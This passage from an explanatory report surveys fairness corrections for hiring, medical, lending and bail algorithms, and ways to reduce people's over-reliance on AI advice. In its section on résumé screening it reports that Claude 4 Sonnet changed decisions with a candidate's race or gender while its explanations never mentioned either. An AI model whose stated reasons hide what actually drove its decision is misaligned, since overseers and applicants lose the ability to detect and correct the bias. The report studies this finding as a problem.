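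Workday also argued that California's civil rights law did not apply to the case. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" for a company based in California, because it might instead expose Workday to the laws of all 50 states. In June 2026, the court ruled that Workday must face claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*).

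These rulings let the claims proceed but do not decide whether the software discriminated. The case matters for audits because the defendant is the vendor, which may hold records of the same applicant's results at many employers, and a court can order a company to hand over its records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records only because pymetrics agreed to share them, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

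### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers and the employers that use them will have to meet requirements including risk management, data quality and human oversight. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties for hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Act has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so providers will have to choose and justify their own measures of bias. Until the duties apply, applicants can still rely on the EU's older equality laws, which prohibit indirect discrimination in hiring whether or not an employer uses AI.

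## Changing the data, the model or the threshold

A hospital or employer whose audit finds a disparity can try to remove it at three points. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) distinguishes *pre-processing*, which changes the training data, *in-processing*, which builds a fairness requirement into training, and *post-processing*, which changes the output of a finished model. Correcting the label, as the makers of the cost algorithm did, also changes the data. The methods below are mostly for cases where no better label is available.

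### Reweighing the training data

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2012, keeps every record but makes some count more than others in training. Each record gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) ÷ P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the hospital example, each group has 1,000 patients, and the base rates are 50% in A and 20% in B. Half of all patients are in A, 35% are ill, and 25% are ill and in A, so an ill patient in A gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 0.70.

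| | Patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 500 | 0.70 | 350 |
| A, not ill | 500 | 1.30 | 650 |
| B, ill | 200 | 1.75 | 350 |
| B, not ill | 800 | 0.81 | 650 |

In the weighted data, 35% of each group is ill, so group membership alone does not help a model predict illness. The model may still select the groups at different rates because their other inputs differ.

Whether the weights help depends on why the base rates differed. If doctors overlooked illness in B, the weights partly correct for that, although they can't identify which of the patients recorded as healthy are ill. If B really is healthier, the weights distort the estimates. Suppose one patient in each group has a true risk of 50%, and the model can tell the groups apart. The weights multiply the odds of illness by 0.70/1.30 in A and by 1.75/0.81 in B, so a model that fits the weighted data perfectly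 estimates the risk at 35% for the patient in A and 68% for the patient in B.

### Training under a constraint

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average error. Constrained training also limits the gap between groups. For equalised odds, the objective is

minimise error(model), subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ r and |FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ r

Here TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and r is the largest gap the developer will accept. Some methods put a price on the gap instead of a limit:

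minimise error(model) + λ × gap(model)

Suppose one model has an error rate of 15% and a gap of 20 percentage points, and another has an error rate of 17% and a gap of 5 points. With λ = 0.1, the error rate plus λ times the gap is 0.170 for the first model and 0.175 for the second, so training selects the first. With λ = 0.2, the totals are 0.19 and 0.18, so it selects the second. Choosing λ is therefore a value judgment about how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap.

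These methods require data on each person's group during training, but not necessarily when the model is in use. They also control the gap only in the data the developer has, which may be why some of pymetrics' constrained models still showed adverse impact.

### A different threshold for each group

Post-processing leaves the model alone. Hardt and colleagues showed how to reach equalised odds this way, and their simplest version needs only the model's flags. The hospital's model finds 80% of ill patients in both groups, but it flags 20% of the healthy patients in A and only 5% of those in B. Two probabilities can bring B into line with A: *k*, the chance that a flagged patient in B keeps the flag, and *n*, the chance that an unflagged patient in B gets one. They have to satisfy

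0.80*k* + 0.20*n* = 0.80 (ill patients)

0.05*k* + 0.95*n* = 0.20 (healthy patients)

The solution is *k* = 0.96 and *n* = 0.16. The hospital therefore removes a random 4% of B's flags and flags a random 16% of B's other patients. Both groups now have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

This method makes the fewest errors of any that reach equalised odds from these flags, but it is still a poor trade-off. The hospital finds no additional ill patients in either group, and it flags 120 more healthy people in B, which raises total errors from 280 to 400. This happens because, as Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, equalised odds requires a model to classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify.

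The hospital has more options with a score than with a yes-or-no flag. It can meet equal opportunity by setting one threshold per group. To meet equalised odds, it usually has to set two thresholds for at least one group and use a weighted coin flip to decide for people who score between them.

Hardt and colleagues estimated how much each rule would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that the lender profits from customers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The table compares each rule with the most profitable policy, which sets a separate threshold for each of four racial groups without any fairness requirement.

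| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single threshold costs the lender almost nothing, but it leaves Black customers who would not default much less likely to get a loan than white customers who would not default.

### Comparing the methods

Many researchers assumed they could improve on post-processing because it is so simple, and hundreds of papers proposed ways to do so. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested these methods in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* and argued that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Some methods had started from a more accurate model, so their success may have had nothing to do with how they handled fairness. Others left a small gap between groups, while post-processing closed it completely, which lowers accuracy more.

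To make the comparison fair, Cruz and Hardt used a procedure they call *unprocessing*:

1. Take any trained model, including one trained under a fairness constraint, and reset each group's threshold purely for accuracy. This shows how good the underlying scores are.
2. Pick the model that is most accurate after this step.
3. Adjust that one model's thresholds again, this time to get the best accuracy for each permitted gap, from zero upwards.
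4. Compare the results with every other model at the same size of gap.

They trained 1,000 models per test, about 11,000 in total, covering 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. The models predicted outcomes such as income or insurance coverage, using data from the US Census Bureau's community survey and a health survey. On all the datasets, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every alternative at every size of gap, within the margin of statistical error.

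The other methods sometimes helped by improving the predictions. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Adjusting the thresholds could then make the remaining correction. But these methods can be slow, and one popular form of constrained training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

The evidence is strong for data in tables when the goal is equalised odds. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where models may be further from the best possible prediction. Theorists have also constructed cases in which thresholds are not the best method. The comparison is also of little use to an organisation that is not allowed to use race in its decisions, since applying group thresholds requires it to do so.

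### Levelling down

A method can close a gap between two groups by helping the worse-served group or by harming the better-served one. *Levelling down* means harming the better-served group without helping the other. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates this with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white patients. The numbers here are invented, with 100 future cases in each group.

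| Policy | Cases found, Black patients | Cases found, white patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Lower the threshold for Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Then raise the threshold for white patients | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Lower the threshold for Black patients much further | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The third policy satisfies equal opportunity, but it misses ten more cancers than the second without benefiting anyone. The fourth also satisfies equal opportunity and finds the most cancers, but it leads to many more unnecessary scans for Black patients.

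Standard methods tend not to produce the fourth policy because they are designed to find the most accurate way to make two rates equal. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such decisions. Moving both groups' rates towards the middle therefore loses less accuracy than raising one group's rate to match the other's.

It is unclear how common levelling down is. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, after making one of the models more flexible. In both, the gap closed partly because results got worse for the better-served group. Results also improved for the other group, so these are not clear cases of levelling down, and the researchers leave the question open. They cite better evidence from a study of image recognition by Zietlow and colleagues.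 Most of the fairness methods in that study narrowed the gap in true positive rates but lowered the average rate for every group. Developers can easily overlook such losses because papers and toolkits often report only the gap. Publishing each group's rate before and after the correction would reveal them.

One reply is that many decisions distribute something scarce. If a hospital programme has 100 places, the worse-served group can gain places only if the better-served group loses some. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, since they object to losses that bring no such gain. Cancer warnings are not scarce in the same way, although scanners may be.

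Hardt and colleagues give a different defence of strict equality. If a company can't profit from predicting well for one group while predicting badly for another, it has a reason to collect better data on the second. That works when the company itself loses money until the data improves, as the lender does in their example, but in cancer screening it is the patients who are harmed in the meantime.

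Philosophers have debated a similar objection to equality for decades. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, could see something good in abolishing public housing so that nobody has more of it than anyone else. Most egalitarians also value welfare, and can say that such a policy is better in one respect but worse overall. Few of them would defend the third policy in the table. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal ones, such as finding at least 75% of cases in every group. A developer can then meet the standard only by improving results for the groups that fall short, and has no reason to worsen another group's results.

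### When the model moves to another hospital

A correction can also work where developers tested it and fail elsewhere. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with one of five methods meant to remove bias or make models more robust. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

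In Boston, models with ordinary training missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the corrected models closed this gap with little loss of overall performance. But on the task of recognising X-rays with no finding, models with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, as the impossibility theorems would suggest.

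A model's fairness on X-rays from Boston was a poor guide to its fairness on X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the models that were fairer on the Boston X-rays tended to be less fair on the others, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. Overall accuracy on the Boston X-rays predicted accuracy on the others much more reliably.

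In one of their examples, an uncorrected model was trained on X-rays from Stanford. On Stanford patients, it wrongly labelled sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 points for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The new gap equals the old gap plus the difference between the two increases. A developer who has only the original data can measure the old gap but not that difference.

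Yang and colleagues found that the models that stayed fairest on new data encoded the least information about patients' age, sex and race. Choosing models on this basis worked better on average than choosing those with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. This is useful for developers who can't get outside data, but the evidence on race is thin because only two of the six X-ray collections recorded it. Removing such information can also be a mistake when it matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer. A hospital that buys a corrected model still has to test it on its own patients, and retest it as its patients change.

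### Harm that comes later

Even a correction that works as intended can harm the people it selects. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of lending in which a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If ρ is the chance of repayment, the expected change is

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A borrower's score rises on average only when ρ, the chance of repayment, is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when that chance is 80%. If the bank simply maximises profit, it therefore lends only to people whose scores will rise on average.

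Demographic parity can push the bank below both limits. Suppose it would normally lend to 20 of 100 people in a disadvantaged group, each with an 80% chance of repaying. They gain 30 points each on average, which raises the group's mean score by 6. To match the other group's selection rate, the bank also lends to 30 more people, who each have a 50% chance of repaying and lose 37.5 points on average. Overall, the rule meant to help the group lowers its mean score by about 5 points.

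Liu and colleagues found the same effect when they applied the model to the 2003 credit scores. Demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan. It did not when a default cost ten times what the bank earned, because the bank then lent more cautiously to everyone. Equal opportunity did not lower the average in either case, but the researchers proved that it can under other conditions.

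The result assumes a single round of lending in which a refusal has no effect on the applicant's score. If the bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, the extra borrowers are safer than they look, and fairness rules are more likely to help. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds with the same credit data and reached a more favourable conclusion. Without a fairness rule, the advantaged group prospered while the other stagnated. Demographic parity hurt the advantaged group at first, but both groups ended up better off. These findings all come from hypothetical loans, so they show that equal selection can do harm or good, but not which is more likely at a real bank.

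A lender could also aim directly at the later outcome. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's expected improvement while capping the bank's loss of profit, and *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) adds limits on later harm as constraints on training. Both approaches require a good estimate of how a decision changes someone's life, which is often harder to get than a prediction of repayment.

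### Instructions and internal edits in language models

An employer that uses a language model to screen résumés often can't retrain it, so the obvious correction is to instruct it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks, who found that realistic hiring prompts revealed biases that simple prompts had not, tested four anti-discrimination instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

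Averaged over the four, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small 24B, was 2 percentage points in favour of Black candidates with a simple prompt and 11 points when the prompt also described a real company. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Removing the company's language about diversity made little difference. Asking the models to reason before deciding removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates.

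Reading the models' explanations didn't help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

They then edited the models' activations, or internal representations of the text. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on simple invented cases that differ in the race or gender of the person described, and average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction, u.
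2. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
3. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 4 along this direction and the other averages 2, every candidate ends up at 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same. Activation steering, described earlier for cognitive biases, instead shifts every activation by the same amount, so it would leave the two groups just as far apart.

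In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had derived the directions from unrelated examples. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

These results are good evidence against relying on instructions alone, but weaker evidence that internal edits will work in general. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which Karvonen and Marks cite, removed only about half of the racial bias in two smaller models and transferred poorly between prompts. Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and all their models are now old. They also measured whether matched résumés got the same answer, which doesn't show whether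 the model picks good candidates. The edit requires access to a model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial chatbot would have to ask the developer to make it.

### Using group membership to correct for it

Most of these corrections require knowing who belongs to which group, and the law may forbid using that information. Liu and colleagues note that group thresholds may face legal challenges in lending. In American hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Group thresholds, which did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, are therefore the hardest of these methods for an American employer to use.

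Constrained training avoids an explicit rule for each group, but a flexible model can still use proxies to treat the groups differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Lohaus and colleagues as evidence that methods for enforcing demographic parity implicitly do this. A developer could then in effect use race while leaving it out of the formula, and it is not obvious why that should be more acceptable than using it openly.

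The information is often missing anyway, as it was for most applicants in the pymetrics records. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the method of Hardt and colleagues assumes that each person's true group is known. Suppose the hospital calculates its correction from accurate records, but later records a fifth of each group's patients as members of the other group. If these mistakes are unrelated to illness, the false positive rates will be about 22% in A and 17% in B instead of 20% in both. These rates are still closer than the original 20% and 5%, but the hospital could not see the remaining gap in its own records.

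## Changing how people use the recommendation

An organisation that can't change a model, or isn't allowed to use group membership to correct it, can still change how its staff use the recommendations. It can warn or train staff, or make them decide before they see the recommendation. It can add an explanation or show the model's bias. It can also make agreeing with the model take more effort, for example by asking for a written reason.

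Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias. This duty starts in December 2027 for hiring systems. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision or the skills overseers need.

### Less reliance or less bias

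Most experiments on these interventions measure how often people follow wrong advice. People can do better on that measure by distrusting all advice, which makes their decisions worse overall when the system is usually right.

Suppose a system advises on 500 people in group A and 500 in group B. Its advice is right 90% of the time, but 80 of its 100 errors concern group B. Staff decide correctly in 95% of cases when the advice is right and 40% when it is wrong. One intervention makes staff more sceptical of all advice, which lowers the first figure to 90% and raises the second to 70%. Another helps them recognise wrong advice, which raises the second figure to 70% and leaves the first at 95%.

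| | Correct decisions, group A | Correct decisions, group B | Gap | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 464 | 431 | 33 | 105 |
| More sceptical of all advice | 446 | 434 | 12 | 120 |
| Better at recognising wrong advice | 470 | 455 | 15 | 75 |

Both interventions halve the number of errors after wrong advice, from 60 to 30. But general scepticism increases total errors, because people also reject more of the correct advice. It produces the smallest gap between the groups, mainly by making decisions about group A worse. To distinguish the two interventions, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong advice and for each group.

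### Warnings

Vicente and Matute tested warnings with the tissue-sample task from their earlier work. In that work, people who had used a simulated AI system kept making its errors after it was switched off.

In the first experiment, 175 students used the system. Some read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error. Half of them also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the system got wrong.

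| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI system on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

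The second experiment gives the best evidence for warnings, since the general warning roughly halved both kinds of error. In the third, a planned replication, warned and unwarned users of the system did not differ significantly in either phase. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over. They point out that after the system was switched off, unwarned users made significantly more errors than people who had never had advice, while warned users did not. That doesn't show that warned and unwarned users differed from each other. In all three experiments, however, warned users made fewer errors than unwarned users after the switch-off, so a modest effect is plausible.

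The researchers also recommend telling users the error rate instead of the accuracy rate, but the evidence for this is weak. In the first experiment, the two ways of stating the same accuracy did not produce significantly different results. The only significant difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no accuracy information, in the second half of the assisted samples.

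Ignorance of the system's errors doesn't seem to be the main problem. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy made the most errors, even though their estimate of how often it was wrong (22%) was closer to the true rate (17%) than the estimates of either informed group.

In the first experiment, warned students did no worse on the samples where the system was right, so there is no sign that they became too sceptical. But this task was very unlikely to reveal harm from excess scepticism, because people working alone got 96% of the critical samples right and could ignore the system with little loss of accuracy. Ignoring the system would do more harm if the user were a doctor who needed its help.

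### Training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% consulted them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

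Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the average drop in those cases was about 28 points.

Training therefore did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because all of them had taken the course. There was also no group without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may have arisen because correct advice helped the other physicians. Those who got flawed advice may have done little worse than they would have alone.

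### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing functions* interrupt people at each decision to make them think before they accept an answer, unlike a warning, which people read once at the start of a task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought the method to AI advice. They showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs worked differently:

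- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their choice.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The table shows how often people removed the right ingredient.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

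With the forcing designs, people followed wrong advice on the ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. They still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A quarter of the advice was wrong, so the averages imply that after correct advice, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. This loss after correct advice mostly cancelled the gain after wrong advice, much as with general scepticism in the earlier example. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether deciding first works better than just waiting.

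People in this experiment found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but any difference in how much they liked or trusted them was small enough to be chance. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike the designs that help them most, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* describes a trade-off between better decisions and frustration, but the ratings support a weaker claim. People who trusted the system more did tend to do worse when it was wrong.

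Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. However, both groups got much better at choosing which ingredient to remove (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group), so the benefit was clearly unequal on only one of the two measures.

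The meal experiment can't show whether forcing makes decisions more equitable, because the system's errors did not disadvantage any group of people.

Other research suggests that the timing of the advice matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. The effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

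Deciding before seeing the recommendation only partly protects people from the AI's bias. The analysts studied by Herdagdelen and colleagues often reversed their answers when the AI agent disagreed with them, and even the first answers of Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards the network's bias. Answering first can limit the influence of the current recommendation, but the person may already have learned the bias from previous ones.

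### Explanations and displays of bias

People who check an explanation should be able to reject advice that rests on bad reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI systems performed together.

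Explanations may help more when they are easy to check. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar. Some saw a full explanation of the AI system's suggestion, while others saw only part of one, which was meant to make them work out the rest. Both kinds of explanation reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People high in need for cognition benefited more from the explanations than others. A recruiter can't check a prediction of how well an applicant will do in a job the way these participants could check a path, by adding up its length.

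A display can also tell people that the system may be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans who had no expertise in parole. Half were Black and half white, with equal numbers of men and women. The participants decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from an altered version of the COMPAS data, in which race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending.

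Each participant worked in three ways: alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart. The chart showed how strongly the system supposedly favoured one ethnic group and how much each input contributed. The researchers simulated the advice so that it was right half the time for every group, and generated the figures in the charts at random.

For each participant, the researchers measured how much accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The last column of the table shows the average gap that luck alone would produce if people judged every group equally well and got 60% of decisions right, which is close to their actual accuracy in all three conditions.

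| | Decisions per person | Ethnic gap | Sex gap | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With AI advice | 16 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With AI advice and chart | 32 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts reduced ethnic and sex bias compared with unaided judgment, but they describe the gain over balanced AI advice without a chart as marginal. The differences between conditions were statistically significant on seven of their ten measures of disparity.

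Even the larger reduction may only reflect the number of decisions people made. Someone who makes four decisions about each group can easily get three right for one and two right for the other, which is a gap of 25 points. With 16 decisions per group, chance usually produces smaller gaps. The gaps in the study are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate expected from chance as the number of decisions grows. The sex gap also fell as much as the ethnic gap, which would be odd if the charts caused the change, because they mentioned only ethnicity. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Giving each condition the same number of decisions would settle the question.

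Participants also rated the system as less usable with the charts (65 out of 100) than with advice alone (73) or no AI (76). Their agreement with the advice hardly changed (57% with the charts and 59% without), so the charts did not measurably reduce automation bias. The experiment could not test whether people can use an accurate display to correct a biased system, because neither the advice nor the charts contained useful information.

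### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller objects that most forcing designs still explain only the machine's answer. The alternative is *hypothesis-driven* support, in which the system helps people weigh the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this approach with recommendations in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI, and another could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The other three groups got recommendations alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The recommendations came from GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had selected to be 70% accurate.

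Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the researchers looked at how much evidence people needed before they said yes. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person detects, and F is the share of absent themes that the person wrongly reports. Z converts each share to a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling real themes from absent ones. A higher c means that the person needs more evidence before reporting a theme, and a c of zero means that they lean neither way.

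Two people can be equally accurate but have very different thresholds. In this invented example, two investigators each assess 100 guilty and 100 innocent people.

| | Guilty people identified | Innocent people accused | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator 1 | 60 | 20 | 140 of 200 | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| Investigator 2 | 80 | 40 | 140 of 200 | 1.1 | −0.29 |

Both are right 70% of the time, so an employer who compared only their accuracy would not notice that the second accuses twice as many innocent people.

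In the experiment, recommendations lowered c by 0.19 alone, 0.34 with an explanation, and 0.21 with tools for exploring alternatives. AI support without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09, which was not significantly different from no AI. People who knew more about this kind of puzzle were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds did not differ from other people's. The participants were members of the public, so the result is weak evidence about trained professionals.

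A lower threshold isn't always worse, although Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". The baseline value of c was about 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and recommendations moved them closer to neutral. That would be harmful if a yes meant accusing someone, but it could be useful in screening for a treatable disease. Hypothesis-driven support may also have shifted the threshold, because a non-significant difference of 0.09 doesn't prove that it stayed the same.

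People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation. Keeping staff closer to their own standards of evidence would therefore slow an organisation's decisions, and those standards may themselves be biased. For example, a recruiter who demands more evidence of ability from women than from men could keep doing so, with no recommendation to prompt a second look.

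## Whether real decisions became more equitable

Volunteers in a laboratory don't have to face voters or a full jail. To find out whether a tool made real decisions more equitable, researchers have to compare decisions made with it and without it, separately for each group:

change in the gap = (A − B with the tool) − (A − B without the tool)

One way to measure equity is to compare how often two groups get the better decision. Suppose judges release 70% of white and 60% of Black defendants without a risk score, and 80% and 68% with one. The gap grows from 10 to 12 percentage points, although both groups are better off. Researchers also need to know the outcomes of these decisions, such as whether the released defendants came back to court. Because other things can change when a tool is introduced, the better studies assign it at random or compare the cases it affected with similar cases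 it did not.

Ge and colleagues showed that a fair score can lead to unfair decisions if people follow it more often for one group than for another. This can happen even when every judge treats both groups alike. In this invented example, a score recommends releasing every defendant in the table. Judges in North County start to follow it, while judges in South County ignore it.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released before | Released after |
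|---|---|---|---|---|
| North County | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| South County | 300 | 300 | 30% | 30% |

Across both counties, the release rate rises from 30% to 45% for white defendants and from 30% to 35% for Black defendants. No judge considers race, but a 10-point gap appears because most of the Black defendants are in the county that ignores the score.

### Bail in Kentucky

Something close to this happened in Kentucky, which has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Defendants given money bail must pay to leave jail, so the recommendation was meant to keep more people out.

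Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the risk assessment's recommendation, but it rose by only 4. More than half of the initial gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, according to a 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020).

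Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied how the law affected white and Black defendants in about 142,000 cases. Judges had received the risk predictions before 2011, and only the recommendation was new. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them to estimate how bail would have changed without it.

Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants. Among defendants with low or moderate scores, the recommendation raised this rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. The difference remained when Albright compared defendants with identical scores.

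Judges' departures from the recommendation account for about two-thirds of the resulting gap. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, since Black defendants had higher scores on average, partly because they had more missed court dates and earlier felonies on record.

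Albright's later analysis found that the law's effect differed by race mostly because judges responded to the law differently, not because they trusted a low score less when the defendant was Black. Albright had reported in 2019 that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants, a finding that The Intercept also describes. When the later analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants had changed their decisions less for everyone. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30% are. Stevenson had found the same pattern in release rates.

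Judges in counties with more Black defendants may still have ignored the recommendation for reasons connected with race. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave these judges, who are elected, less political cover, but did not test this directly. Training each judge to treat white and Black defendants with the same score alike would leave most of the gap in place. Persuading the counties that ignored the recommendation to follow it would reduce the gap more.

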